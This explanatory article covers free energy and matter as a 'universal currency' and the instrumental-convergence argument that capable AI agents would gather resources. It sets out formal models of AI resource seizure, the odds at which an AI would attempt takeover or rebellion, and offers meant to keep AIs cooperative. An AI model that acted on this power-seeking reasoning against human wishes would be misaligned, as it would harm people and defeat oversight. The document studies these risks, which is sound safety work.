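# Free energy and matter as a universal currency for almost any goal

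## What does it mean to call free energy and matter a universal currency?

Several writers on advanced artificial intelligence hold that a capable enough agent will want more free energy, matter, space and time, whatever else it wants. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, such as turning a motor or running a processor. These writers reason that an agent with plenty of these resources could turn them into almost anything, much as a person with plenty of money can buy almost anything. The resources would therefore be worth having even before the agent knows how it will use them. On this view, free energy and matter are a kind of universal currency. The comparison has roots in physics and the history of energy use, where it described living things and human societies.

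The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. For example, someone who wants to see a sister in another city will want a train ticket. Most instrumental goals change with the final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some do not, so agents with very different final goals will share them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes convergent instrumental goals as those whose attainment raises the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

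Five years earlier, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) had listed these resources in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He said that anything one wants to do, in computation or in the physical world, takes "four fundamental physical resources: space, time, matter, and free energy", and that having more of them means achieving almost any goal better. He allowed that designers could give a system goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain. Omohundro (2013) was a little more guarded in *Rational agents have universal drives*, writing that "most goals" require physical and computational resources and that more of them "usually" bring better outcomes.

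Bostrom wrote that "with mature technology", basic resources such as time, space, matter and free energy "could be processed to serve almost any goal". The condition about technology matters because a resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it. A medieval farmer, for example, could not have used uranium ore as fuel. Bostrom concluded that agents that cannot easily turn generic physical resources into useful infrastructure may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort. (A generic resource is one whose units are interchangeable, such as joules of energy or kilograms of iron.) His wording also counts matter as a form of free energy, while Omohundro lists the two separately. Whether they are one currency or two depends on how easily an agent can turn one into the other.

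### Energy and free energy

Energy itself makes a poor currency because it is never used up; by the first law of thermodynamics, the total stays constant. Its capacity to do work does run down, and entropy tracks this loss. Entropy measures how many microscopic states are compatible with what is known of a system. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained it with white and black balls in an 1886 lecture on the second law. If the white balls start in one place and the black in another, shaking mixes them, because there are vastly more mixed arrangements than separated ones. Fast molecules in a hot body and slow ones in a cold body are like the separated balls, and contact between the bodies mixes them until the temperature is even. The second law is the observation that total entropy does not fall.

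A worked example for physics students by Judith McGovern (2004) shows how much of a store of heat this makes unavailable for work. Two identical blocks of iron start at 100 °C and 0 °C. If they touch, both settle at 50 °C and produce no work. If an engine runs between them instead, the hot block's entropy falls as it loses heat, and the cold block has to absorb enough heat for its own entropy to rise by at least as much. Only the remaining heat can become work. In the best case, both blocks finish at the geometric mean of their absolute temperatures, √(373 × 273) ≈ 319 kelvin, or 46 °C. The work equals the heat that would have warmed both blocks from 46 °C to 50 °C, which is 14% of the heat that the hot block lost.

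Iron takes about 450 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree. If each block weighs one kilogram, the hot one loses about 24 kilojoules, the cold one gains a little under 21, and the engine delivers 3.5 as work. The pair started with 45 kilojoules more than two blocks at freezing point would hold. The blocks end up lukewarm and still hold 41.5 of those kilojoules, but no engine working between the two can extract any more.

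Free energy puts this into one formula:

F = U − TS

Here U is the system's internal energy, S its entropy, and T the absolute temperature of a bath, meaning surroundings so large that they absorb heat without changing temperature. By the maximum work theorem, a system exchanging heat with a single bath can deliver no more work than the decrease in its F (Jarzynski, 2020, *Brief review of relevant thermodynamics*). The term TS comes from the second law. If the system loses entropy ΔS, the bath must gain at least that much, which requires at least TΔS of heat. The system must give up that energy as heat, and only the rest is free to do work.

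The formula also covers cases in which the energy does not change. Boltzmann described a container with pure nitrogen in the lower half and pure hydrogen in the upper, both at the same pressure and temperature. The separated gases are an improbable arrangement, so mixing them raises S while U stays the same, and F falls. Lord Rayleigh had shown that mixing them by a suitable indirect process, instead of letting them mix freely, turns some of their heat into work. One mole of each gas (2 grams of hydrogen and 28 of nitrogen) at room temperature can yield at most about 3.4 kilojoules, nearly as much as the two iron blocks.

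### Free energy depends on the surroundings

The T in the formula is the bath's temperature, so an object's free energy, unlike its mass, is definite only once someone has specified its surroundings. The word "currency" tends to hide this. In its strict textbook form, F applies to a system that starts and ends at the temperature of the bath. For a system that starts hotter or colder, physicists keep the bath's temperature in the formula and usually call the result availability, or exergy. Swarthmore College's *Week3 Conceptual Overview* (2021), a set of notes for a statistical mechanics course, also includes the bath's pressure. The argument about AI and resources needs this wider sense of free energy.

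For a block with heat capacity C and absolute temperature T₁, in a bath at T, the most work available is

C(T₁ − T) − CT ln(T₁/T)

which is the block's energy above that of its surroundings, less the share that must go into the bath as heat. The same kilogram of iron at 100 °C is worth 6.7 kilojoules in surroundings at 0 °C, 4.2 in a room at 20 °C, and nothing in an oven at 100 °C. A block at 0 °C in the 20 °C room has some free energy too, about 0.3 kilojoules, although it is colder than everything around it, because an engine can run on heat flowing into it.

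The size of the surroundings matters as well as their temperature. The University of Rhode Island's *Work extracted from finite heat reservoir in finite environment*, an exercise for physics students, replaces the bath with an environment of limited heat capacity. This environment warms up as it takes in heat, so less work can be extracted from any further heat. For the same reason, the hot block yields 3.5 kilojoules of work with a single cold block but 6.7 with an unlimited supply of cold. The chemistry of the surroundings matters too, since coal is a fuel only where there is oxygen to burn it.

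Negentropy is a related quantity that does not refer to a bath. It is how far a system's entropy lies below the maximum possible for its energy. A paper on how a far-future civilisation might spend its resources, by Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, measures it in bits:

negentropy = (S_max − S) / ln 2

with entropy in units that set Boltzmann's constant k to one; in ordinary units the divisor is k ln 2. The two iron blocks together hold about 10²⁴ bits. The hot block by itself holds none, because its temperature is already even throughout, and yet it has 6.7 kilojoules of free energy as soon as a bath at 0 °C is available. So the two measures can disagree about the same object. Which one an agent should count depends on whether it has a bath to use, or only reservoirs. A reservoir, in the sense that Bennett and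 colleagues give the word, is a bounded store that the agent can control and use up, such as a battery. They regard negentropy as the more fundamental of the two, and they trace an error in the paper they criticise to an assumption that all of a reservoir's energy can do work.

### Where the comparison comes from

Boltzmann's lecture already applies the main idea to life. He argued that living things are in "a struggle for entropy", which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. (In later vocabulary, they compete for negentropy, or room for entropy to grow.) They do not compete for raw materials, because air, water and soil are abundant, or for energy, because every body around them holds plenty of it, though as heat they cannot use. Plants spread their leaves to catch the sun's energy on its way to the cold earth, and animals fight over what the plants make.

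A simpler version of Boltzmann's line says that "available energy" is the main object at stake in the struggle for existence. Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, lists it as cited in a 1922 paper by Alfred Lotka, an early theorist of energy in evolution. The English translation of the lecture has "entropy" instead of "available energy". The paraphrase is sound physics, but it leaves out Boltzmann's remark that raw materials were hardly scarce for the organisms he had in mind, which bears on the place of matter in the currency.

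Erwin Schrödinger (1944) argued in *What is Life?* that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", meaning that it takes in order from its environment to make up for the disorder it produces by living. He thought the benefit of eating could not come from new atoms, because any atom of nitrogen or sulphur is as good as any other of its kind, or from calories, because an adult's energy content stays constant.

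In a later note, Schrödinger wrote that for physicists he would have spoken of free energy, but had avoided the term because lay readers would hear only "energy". He also granted an objection from the physicist Franz Simon, who had pointed out that the argument from order does not explain why people have to eat complicated organic compounds and not charcoal or diamond pulp. Unburnt coal together with oxygen, Schrödinger explained, is highly ordered in the physicist's sense. He withdrew the joke about menus, since a body needs energy to replace the heat it gives off, and giving off heat is how it gets rid of entropy. Simon's charcoal is a good test of the idea of a universal currency, because it holds plenty of free energy that a furnace can use but a person cannot live on. Bostrom's condition of mature technology addresses the same difference between having a resource and having the equipment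 to convert it.

The word "currency" comes from Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy. His *Energy In World History*, first published in 1994, opens with the statement that energy is "the only universal currency", because nothing gets done without transforming it. He used the line again in a 1999 book, from which Fred Spier quotes it, and it introduces his 2017 history, *Energy and civilization*. Taken literally, the line names the wrong quantity, since the lukewarm blocks still hold nearly all of their energy but can do no work on each other. The version worth testing is that free energy is the universal currency. Smil's account of history is closer to the physics than his slogan, because he describes societies depending on ever more concentrated and versatile forms of energy. He also names Lotka as a forerunner, and *What did Lotka really say?*, a reassessment of Lotka's papers, finds that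 Lotka had available energy in mind throughout.

### Acceptance, exchange and sufficiency

Someone who compares free energy and matter to money could be making any of at least three separate claims, depending on which of money's useful properties they have in mind.

**Acceptance** is the claim that almost every goal can use the resource, in the way that almost every shop takes cash. Omohundro's 2007 sentence is a claim of this kind, as is the part of Bostrom's about serving almost any goal. Such a claim can be true even if the resource helps only a little, and it does not settle whether gathering more is worth the effort. A counterexample would be a goal that an agent could pursue no better with a galaxy's worth of the resource than with a small amount.

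**Exchange** is the claim that the resources convert into one another, and into things like computation and machinery, at known rates. Physics does supply some rates. The maximum work theorem gives one, and Landauer's limit gives another: erasing one bit of information into a bath at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. But these are limits that real conversions don't quite reach. The engine between the iron blocks reaches 14% only if it runs reversibly, which in practice means infinitely slowly, so a better rate in joules takes more time, which is also on Omohundro's list. Any faster conversion permanently loses some free energy, whereas money can change hands many times and keep its value.

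**Sufficiency** is the claim that an agent with enough of these resources needs nothing else. It is much the strongest of the three claims, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom states it explicitly. They say that resources help an agent pursue its goal, which doesn't imply that resources are enough to achieve it. Still, the idea of a universal currency suggests sufficiency, and Schrödinger's remark about atoms gives it some support. If any atom is as good as another of its kind, then an agent that knows how to arrange atoms could in principle build any kind of object from generic matter and free energy. But that knowledge is a further requirement, and it is not on the list of four. Some people also want a particular thing, arrangement, place or moment that no amount of anything else can replace, such as a grandmother's ring rather than a perfect copy of it.

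The difference between these claims matters for an AI that gathers resources for people who have not yet decided what they want. Such an AI aims to give them what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning control over the future that they can decide how to use later. If acceptance and exchange hold but sufficiency fails, the AI could deliver an enormous stock of free energy and matter after using up something those people would have chosen to keep in order to gather it.

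## Why would almost every goal be served by more of them?

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The agent's final goal determines the output, which might be money, world peace or proofs of theorems, but the inputs are always the four resources on Omohundro's list.

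Omohundro also argued that capable agents would come to fit this description. Suppose someone prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and time for no gain. A system that can modify itself has a reason to remove such flaws, because they waste resources it could use for its goal.

From there he inferred that an agent will try to acquire more "if its goals are improved by having more resources". The claim is that almost every goal meets this condition.

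### The resource balance principle

Omohundro's resource balance principle concerns how an agent divides what it already has. His example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more space for the heart would help the body more than the same space for the lungs, the design improves by taking space from the lungs. In the best design, a little more space would help the body equally in either organ. Omohundro later applied the principle to sense organs, memories and the effort a system spends on mathematical theorems.

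Suppose an agent has 100 units of free energy to divide between computing and construction. Using x units for computing adds 20√x to its utility, and using y units for construction adds 15√y, so each use has diminishing returns. An even split gives a utility of about 247.5. One more unit would then add about 1.41 in computing but only 1.06 in construction, so the agent does better by moving energy from construction to computing. The best split is 64 units for computing and 36 for construction, which gives 160 + 90 = 250. Another unit would then add about 1.25 in either use.

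The 1.25 is the value to this agent of one more unit of energy. With a total of T units, the best split gives 25√T, so one more unit adds about 12.5/√T. An agent with 10,000 units would still gain from another one, though only about 0.125. The simplest reason to expect acceptance to hold widely is that a goal may have hundreds of possible uses for energy, and more energy helps as long as at least one of them can still benefit.

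Gathering resources is one of the uses that compete for the budget. Using one unit to build a solar panel that later returns two is worthwhile for an agent that can wait. But the principle only works if the agent can move resources between uses, which is part of the exchange claim. Under it, some uses may get nothing, if even their first unit would do more good elsewhere.

### A formal model of taking resources

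Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. Once the agent halts, its utility is a sum over the regions' final states:

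U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always picks a strategy that makes U as large as possible. "Resources" here can mean more than energy and matter. For example, a machine can be a resource that the agent must have before it can turn ore into steel.

In the theorems, a null action is one that produces no new resources. An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's state doesn't affect its utility, so anything it does there is purely instrumental. A cheap lunch is a course of action within one region that may require borrowing resources, never leaves the agent with less than it put in, and at some point produces new resources. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no borrowing.

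Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and there is a cheap lunch there that needs only resources its best plan leaves idle. Theorem 1 shows that at least one optimal strategy then takes new resources from that region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the best plan. This changes nothing in the other regions, and the agent does not care what changes in this one, so taking the resources is exactly as good for the agent as leaving them alone.

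Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent is certain to take a region's resources. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without drawing on this one. If the proceeds of a cheap lunch in this region would let it get more than u from the others, every optimal strategy takes resources from this region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δu, the agent is certain to take resources if they would let it get more than u + Δu elsewhere.

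Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 2 assumes that the extra resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere, which is the acceptance claim for that agent. It proves that an agent for which acceptance holds will act on it. They also conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but their model does not measure how many possible goals meet the condition. The model does support the weaker claim that extra resources never hurt, because an agent can leave them unused and still follow any strategy that was open to it before.

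The paper's formal definition of a cheap lunch is also narrower than its example of solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. The definition requires the agent to keep all the resources it put in at every step, which fits borrowing a tool better than making an investment. An investment could still be worthwhile in the model, but Theorem 1 as proved does not cover one.

### The Bit Universe

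To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much the agent cares about the region each 1 is in.

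In a simple example, an agent starts with no energy and has two regions of four bits each. Region A is 0000 and has weight 1. Region H is 1011 and has weight 0 because the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to get the energy to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s in A. If it burns all four bits of H, it can change every bit of A and end with four 1s. Burning H's bits is a free lunch that lets the agent get more 1s in A, so Theorem 2 applies. In this case, every optimal strategy burns all of H.

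Now let the agent care about H, with each 1 there worth w. The best outcome depends on w as follows:

| Value of a 1 in H | H at the end | 1s in A at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | XXXX | 4 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | two 1s and two Xs | 3 | 3 + 2w |
| More than 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 + 4w |

Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent will take energy from H when w is below ½, because H can then change the agent's utility by at most 4w, which is less than it would gain from two extra 1s in A. The agent still burns part of H at higher values of w, until w reaches 1. Above 1, it burns bits of A to perfect H. The original pattern, 1011, does not survive in any of the three rows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that if humans live in H and want it to stay as it is, an agent that cares about H in some other way may be no safer for them than one that doesn't care about H at all.

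Their general result for an indifferent agent requires the other regions to contain at least as many 0s as H has bits. This condition means the agent can use all the energy H can supply. Suppose A had started as 1100. The agent would burn two of H's bits to change A's two 0s, and would then have everything it wanted. Theorem 1 still allows it to burn the rest of H, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

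### What the model takes for granted

In the Bit Universe, every burnt bit yields the same unit of energy, whether it was a 0 or a 1 and whichever region it came from. The agent can use that energy anywhere, with no loss in transport. Because the toy world has a perfect energy currency built in, it can't show whether the real world has one.

The example's goals are equally easy to serve with resources. Only final states count, so it cannot matter where a 1 came from, when something happened or how long it lasted. A 1 that the agent has just made counts as much as one that was there from the beginning. Because utility is a sum over regions, the agent also cannot want two regions to match. Resources serve the agent's goal so well in this example, but its goals leave out everything that might make one bit irreplaceable. The general model allows a slightly wider range of goals, since a region's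 state could include a record of its past.

In the model, acting in one place also does not delay acting in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter, equal to about ten days of sunlight. They argue that an agent indifferent to life would leave this energy alone only if collecting it used up more than it yielded. The far larger supply in space would not be reason enough to leave it. They also argue that such an agent would trade for resources instead of taking them only as long as trading brought in more.

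This follows in the model because the agent acts in every region at every step. A real agent with a limited number of machines would send them wherever they gained the most, as the resource balance principle implies, so it might not get to Earth until later. That could delay the danger considerably, but would not remove it if the agent could keep building machines.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they also idealise the agent by assuming it finds the best strategy without effort or error. They expect a less perfect agent to take the same resources if it can work out how, but the model does not predict when it could.

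### Modest goals and 32 paperclips

The agent with region A at 1100 had no use for more energy after two bits, and many ordinary goals, such as making a cup of tea, also seem to need only a little. Bostrom considered a similar objection, that a superintelligence with no rivals to worry about might want only enough resources to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world.

He replied that an agent could always find a use for more resources. It could think faster and for longer, create new lives, keep backups or build defences. He added that resources would become easier to acquire. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching just one could eventually give it control of much of the observable universe. Resources that took so little effort to acquire would be worth having even if they did very little good.

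Bostrom's most extreme example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be quite sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use extra resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but he argues that the agent will keep checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

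Suppose the agent's utility is the probability that it has succeeded. It is 99.9% sure once it has made the paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.0009 to its utility, the second 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each check also subtracts one billionth from its utility, the sixth is still worth making because it adds nine billionths. The seventh would add only nine-tenths of a billionth, so the agent stops after six.

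Bostrom says the agent could go on acquiring resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". This condition is hard to meet. Even if the designers wrote no such cost into the goal, collecting more resources might put the paperclips at risk, for instance by alarming people who could destroy them. The example also assumes that another check always removes some doubt, but repeating a check would not help if every check shared the same sensor fault.

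Bostrom names other limits elsewhere in the paper. Rivals may already have taken everything within a latecomer's reach. He also lists reasons a superintelligence might not develop some technology, and most of them apply to gathering resources too. It may foresee no use for the result, discount the future too heavily to invest, hold a final value that requires it to abstain, or have promised not to.

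### When a reason is strong enough

The 32-paperclip agent has some reason to acquire a galaxy, but that doesn't mean it has enough reason to try. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, made this distinction in a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argued that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, had often left it vague. The essay is about seeking power against human wishes, and taking resources is one way to do that.

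According to Carlsmith, an AI will seek power only if it acts on plans and cares about outcomes far enough ahead to acquire the power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from breaking into more computers. The AI must also judge that seeking power is better overall than its best alternative. That depends on how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it already is.

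A simple version of this comparison treats all of these as numbers, which is stricter than Carlsmith himself requires. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of succeeding after subracting anything the agent dislikes about the steps involved, F the value of failing, and S the value of the best cooperative option. The agent should make the attempt if

pA + (1 − p)F > S

After three checks, the 32-paperclip agent is 99.9999% sure of success, so S is 0.999999. Suppose a galaxy's resources would raise this almost to 1, but a failed attempt to get them would lead to an even chance that the galaxy's owners destroy the paperclips, so F is about 0.5. Then p has to exceed 0.999998, so the agent should not try if it sees more than two chances in a million of failing.

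This explains why Bostrom's example and the everyday intuition about modest goals can both be right. If an agent is nearly certain to succeed and gives up nothing by trying, even the smallest benefit is enough reason to try. Carlsmith makes the same point about the classic arguments for AI takeover, which require only a weak form of instrumental convergence because they assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, how much the agent would gain becomes important.

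### Value that levels off

For some goals, the value of resources rises in proportion to the amount. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can make one from each gram of metal, gains as much from the trillionth gram as from the first. If it holds a billionth of what it could seize, and failure would leave it with nothing, it should make the attempt whenever its chance of success is better than one in a billion. At the other extreme, the 32-paperclip agent gets nearly all of its value from the first few grams.

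The difference matters for what people could offer an AI to keep it cooperative. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill start with an AI for which value rises in proportion, and which has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Even if it trusted people completely, they would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. They then consider an AI whose utility from w dollars of wealth is

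u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This starts at 0 and levels off towards 1, so even the whole universe is worth less than 1. Suppose rebellion again has a 50% chance of success, and the AI thinks people have a 51% chance of honouring an offer of x dollars. It prefers the offer if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.50. This is true when x is greater than 100 × ln 51, or about 393, so $394 is enough.

An AI of this kind still wants more resources. Given a free choice between one million dollars and two million, it takes the two million. Thornley and MacAskill point out that levelling off changes which risks an agent will take to get more, but need not change how hard it will work for an extra dollar. They agree that an AI with no interest in resources might be safer, but they think it would be hard to train one, since many training tasks require an AI to acquire resources and would reinforce the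 habit.

An agent near the top of its curve can also care a great deal about avoiding losses. Thornley and MacAskill apply the same formula to an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. This AI would turn down an almost certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If more resources would protect it against such a loss, they could be very valuable to it. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the AI would usually still cooperate, because it could use its payment to reduce the harm if the loss occurred.

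Whether each extra unit of resources is worth less to an agent than the last depends on its final goal and on how well resources convert into what it wants. In the example of computing and construction, the square roots could describe an agent that cares less about each additional result, or one that cares equally about every result but finds each harder to produce than the last. Thornley and MacAskill apply this link to training. If an AI values paperclips in proportion to their number, knows that each unit of resources makes one more, and acts rationally, it must value resources in proportion to their amount. Training it to value resources differently has to change its final goal, its beliefs or its rationality. They expect the goal to change, because false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

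In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) give some early evidence about whether such training works. They wrote descriptions of an agent for which money, computing power and other assets quickly lose value as they accumulate, then trained four language models to behave as though they always had the description in front of them. The target was the formula above, under which an agent takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

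Google's two Gemma models made nearly the same choices as when the description was in their prompt. Two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best trained versions of the Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard test. The larger Gemma model overshot and was too cautious in every gamble close to the break-even point. All the gambles were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence of how models choose between stated payoffs than of what they would do with a real chance to acquire resources.

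### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Some preferences take hardly any resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a March 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, considers an AI with an unintended desire for a high score on each task. Its developers could give it the high score unless they caught it undermining their control. Mallen compares the desire to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive people to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

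To find out how large a reward is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a modest reward for certain and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. They would adjust the modest reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then offer that reward for cooperation. If all the AI's unintended preferences were for inexpensive things, it would have no reason to rebel unless its chance of success was at least 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would deliver the reward. An AI that was 90% confident would need about an 89% chance of success.

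A preference that takes few resources to satisfy can be hard to distinguish from one that takes many. An AI might want a high score because training would then strengthen its influence over later models, and no harmless offer would satisfy that. Redwood Research also warns about an AI with mixed motives. If 90% of its motivation were easy to satisfy and 10% were a desire for long-term power, satisfying the 90% could leave the desire for power to determine its behavior. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences, and he regards finding out what an AI really wants as the main obstacle.

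An AI with these preferences might still accept an offer. If it wants a high score, it could use a galaxy's resources to guard the computer that records the score. But the benefit would be as small as the 32-paperclip agent's, and a reliable offer of the score would usually be worth more.

### Goals that count resource use as a cost

One way to build Omohundro's limits on resource use into a goal is to subtract a penalty for each unit the agent uses. In the Bit Universe, suppose the agent loses c for every bit it burns, in any region. It then gains 1 − c when it burns one of H's bits and uses the energy to make a 1 in A. If c is more than 1, the agent leaves all eight bits alone, but if c is even slightly less than 1, it burns all of H, as before.

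Diminishing returns make the agent respond more gradually to a penalty on energy use. The agent that divided its energy between computing and construction gained about 12.5/√T from one more unit, so it would stop at 100 units if the penalty were 1.25 per unit and at 10,000 if it were 0.125. Because a penalty one tenth as large leads the agent to use a hundred times as much energy, a designer who sets the penalty a little too low may get an agent that uses far more than intended.

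It also matters whose resource use the goal counts. If it counts only the agent's own use, the agent can get others to do the work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise a similar worry about satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon in which an agent accepts any plan that is good enough. One such plan could be to build a second, more ambitious agent. If the goal counts everyone's use, the agent may want to control resources to stop other people from using them, and having more resources would help it do that.

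The clearest exceptions to the rule that extra resources never hurt are goals about what the agent itself owns or does. Inheriting a fortune doesn't help someone who has vowed to own almost nothing. The rule depends on the agent always being able to keep extra resources without using them, but just keeping the fortune would break this person's vow.

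## How much computation does a joule buy?

Computation is one of the main things an agent would use free energy for, whether to recount paperclips or to design a spacecraft. Physics sets some minimum energy requirements for computation. The best known is Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 for each bit erased, which Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed in 1961. Computers also perform operations other than erasure, which use energy, matter and time differently.

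### Why erasing a bit costs energy

Landauer's limit follows from the second law. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine has to reset it to 0 whatever it holds.

1. Before the reset, the cell has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards it has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
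4. A bath at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.
5. The cell has the same energy whether it holds a 0 or a 1, so this heat cannot come from the cell. The machine has to supply it as work.

A computation has to dissipate energy only when it loses information. A NOT operation loses none, because it swaps 0 and 1, so anyone can work out the input from the output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random and the circuit keeps only the output, it loses about 1.19 of the two input bits.

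At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, or about 44 billion gigabytes. At 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation today, it can erase at most 3.8 × 10²² bits. An agent in a warm room cannot reach this higher figure by refrigerating its computer, because the refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to 300 kelvin. The work this takes brings the total energy per bit back to at least the room-temperature limit. As with the free energy of an iron block, the limit depends on the temperature of the bath that finally takes the heat.

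The exchange also works in reverse. The IBM physicist Charles Bennett pointed out in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) that a tape full of zeros is a kind of fuel. It can do up to kT ln 2 of work for each bit that becomes random. A blank terabyte at room temperature could supply at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimetres.

Physicists have often used Landauer's limit to answer a puzzle about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and shuts a tiny door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, creating a temperature difference that could run an engine, apparently without using any energy. The usual answer is that the demon has to record what each molecule is doing, and that erasing those records takes at least as much energy as the engine delivers.

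John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law, and so is either unnecessary or insufficient for defending that law against Maxwell's demon. Bennett (2003) thought this one of the best objections. It doesn't challenge the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, though, because anyone who accepts the second law has to accept that limit too. Other critics deny that heat and work have any connection with a mathematical property such as whether an operation can be undone, which experiments can test.

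### Measuring the cost

A group in Lyon made the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The group's memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser switching rapidly between two spots made two traps. The bead stood for 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right.

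At full laser power, the energy barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to jump across by chance. To erase the bit, the group lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT and moved the whole cell so the water dragged the bead left with steadily increasing force. Then they stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

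Slower erasures produced less heat. Bérut and colleagues extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure and got 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical limit of 0.693 kT. That limit applies to the average. Some individual runs produced less heat than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water sometimes carried out the erasure.

The erasure was incomplete, however. At most about 95% of the beads ended in the left trap, because some escaped while the barrier was still rising. A less reliable erasure has a lower minimum energy, only 0.19 kT if it works 80% of the time, so the group averaged over the successful runs. The 2025 review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* attributes the incomplete erasure to limited control over the shape of the traps.

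Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem by using traps that existed only in software. A feedback system tracked the particle and applied whatever force the desired trap would have exerted. Other groups have since approached the limit with electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems.

One of the newest tests shows how much it costs to hurry. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a cantilever, a microscopic springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. The same set-up had already matched Landauer's limit to within 1% for erasures lasting around a fifth of a second. For somewhat faster ones, the average work was about

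W = kT (ln 2 + 4.2 t₀/τ)

where τ is the duration of the erasure and t₀ is the time of one vibration. An erasure lasting 20 vibrations, or 18 milliseconds, costs 0.90 kT, which is 30% above the limit. The bead follows a formula of the same shape, but is far slower. On the fitted curves, a one-second erasure costs an extra 8 kT with the bead and an extra 0.004 kT with the cantilever.

The formula fails for erasures shorter than about two vibrations, because the cantilever heats up faster than the air can cool it. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the traps at these speeds. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's method needed a quarter of the work of the simple method, and it rarely left the bit in the wrong state.

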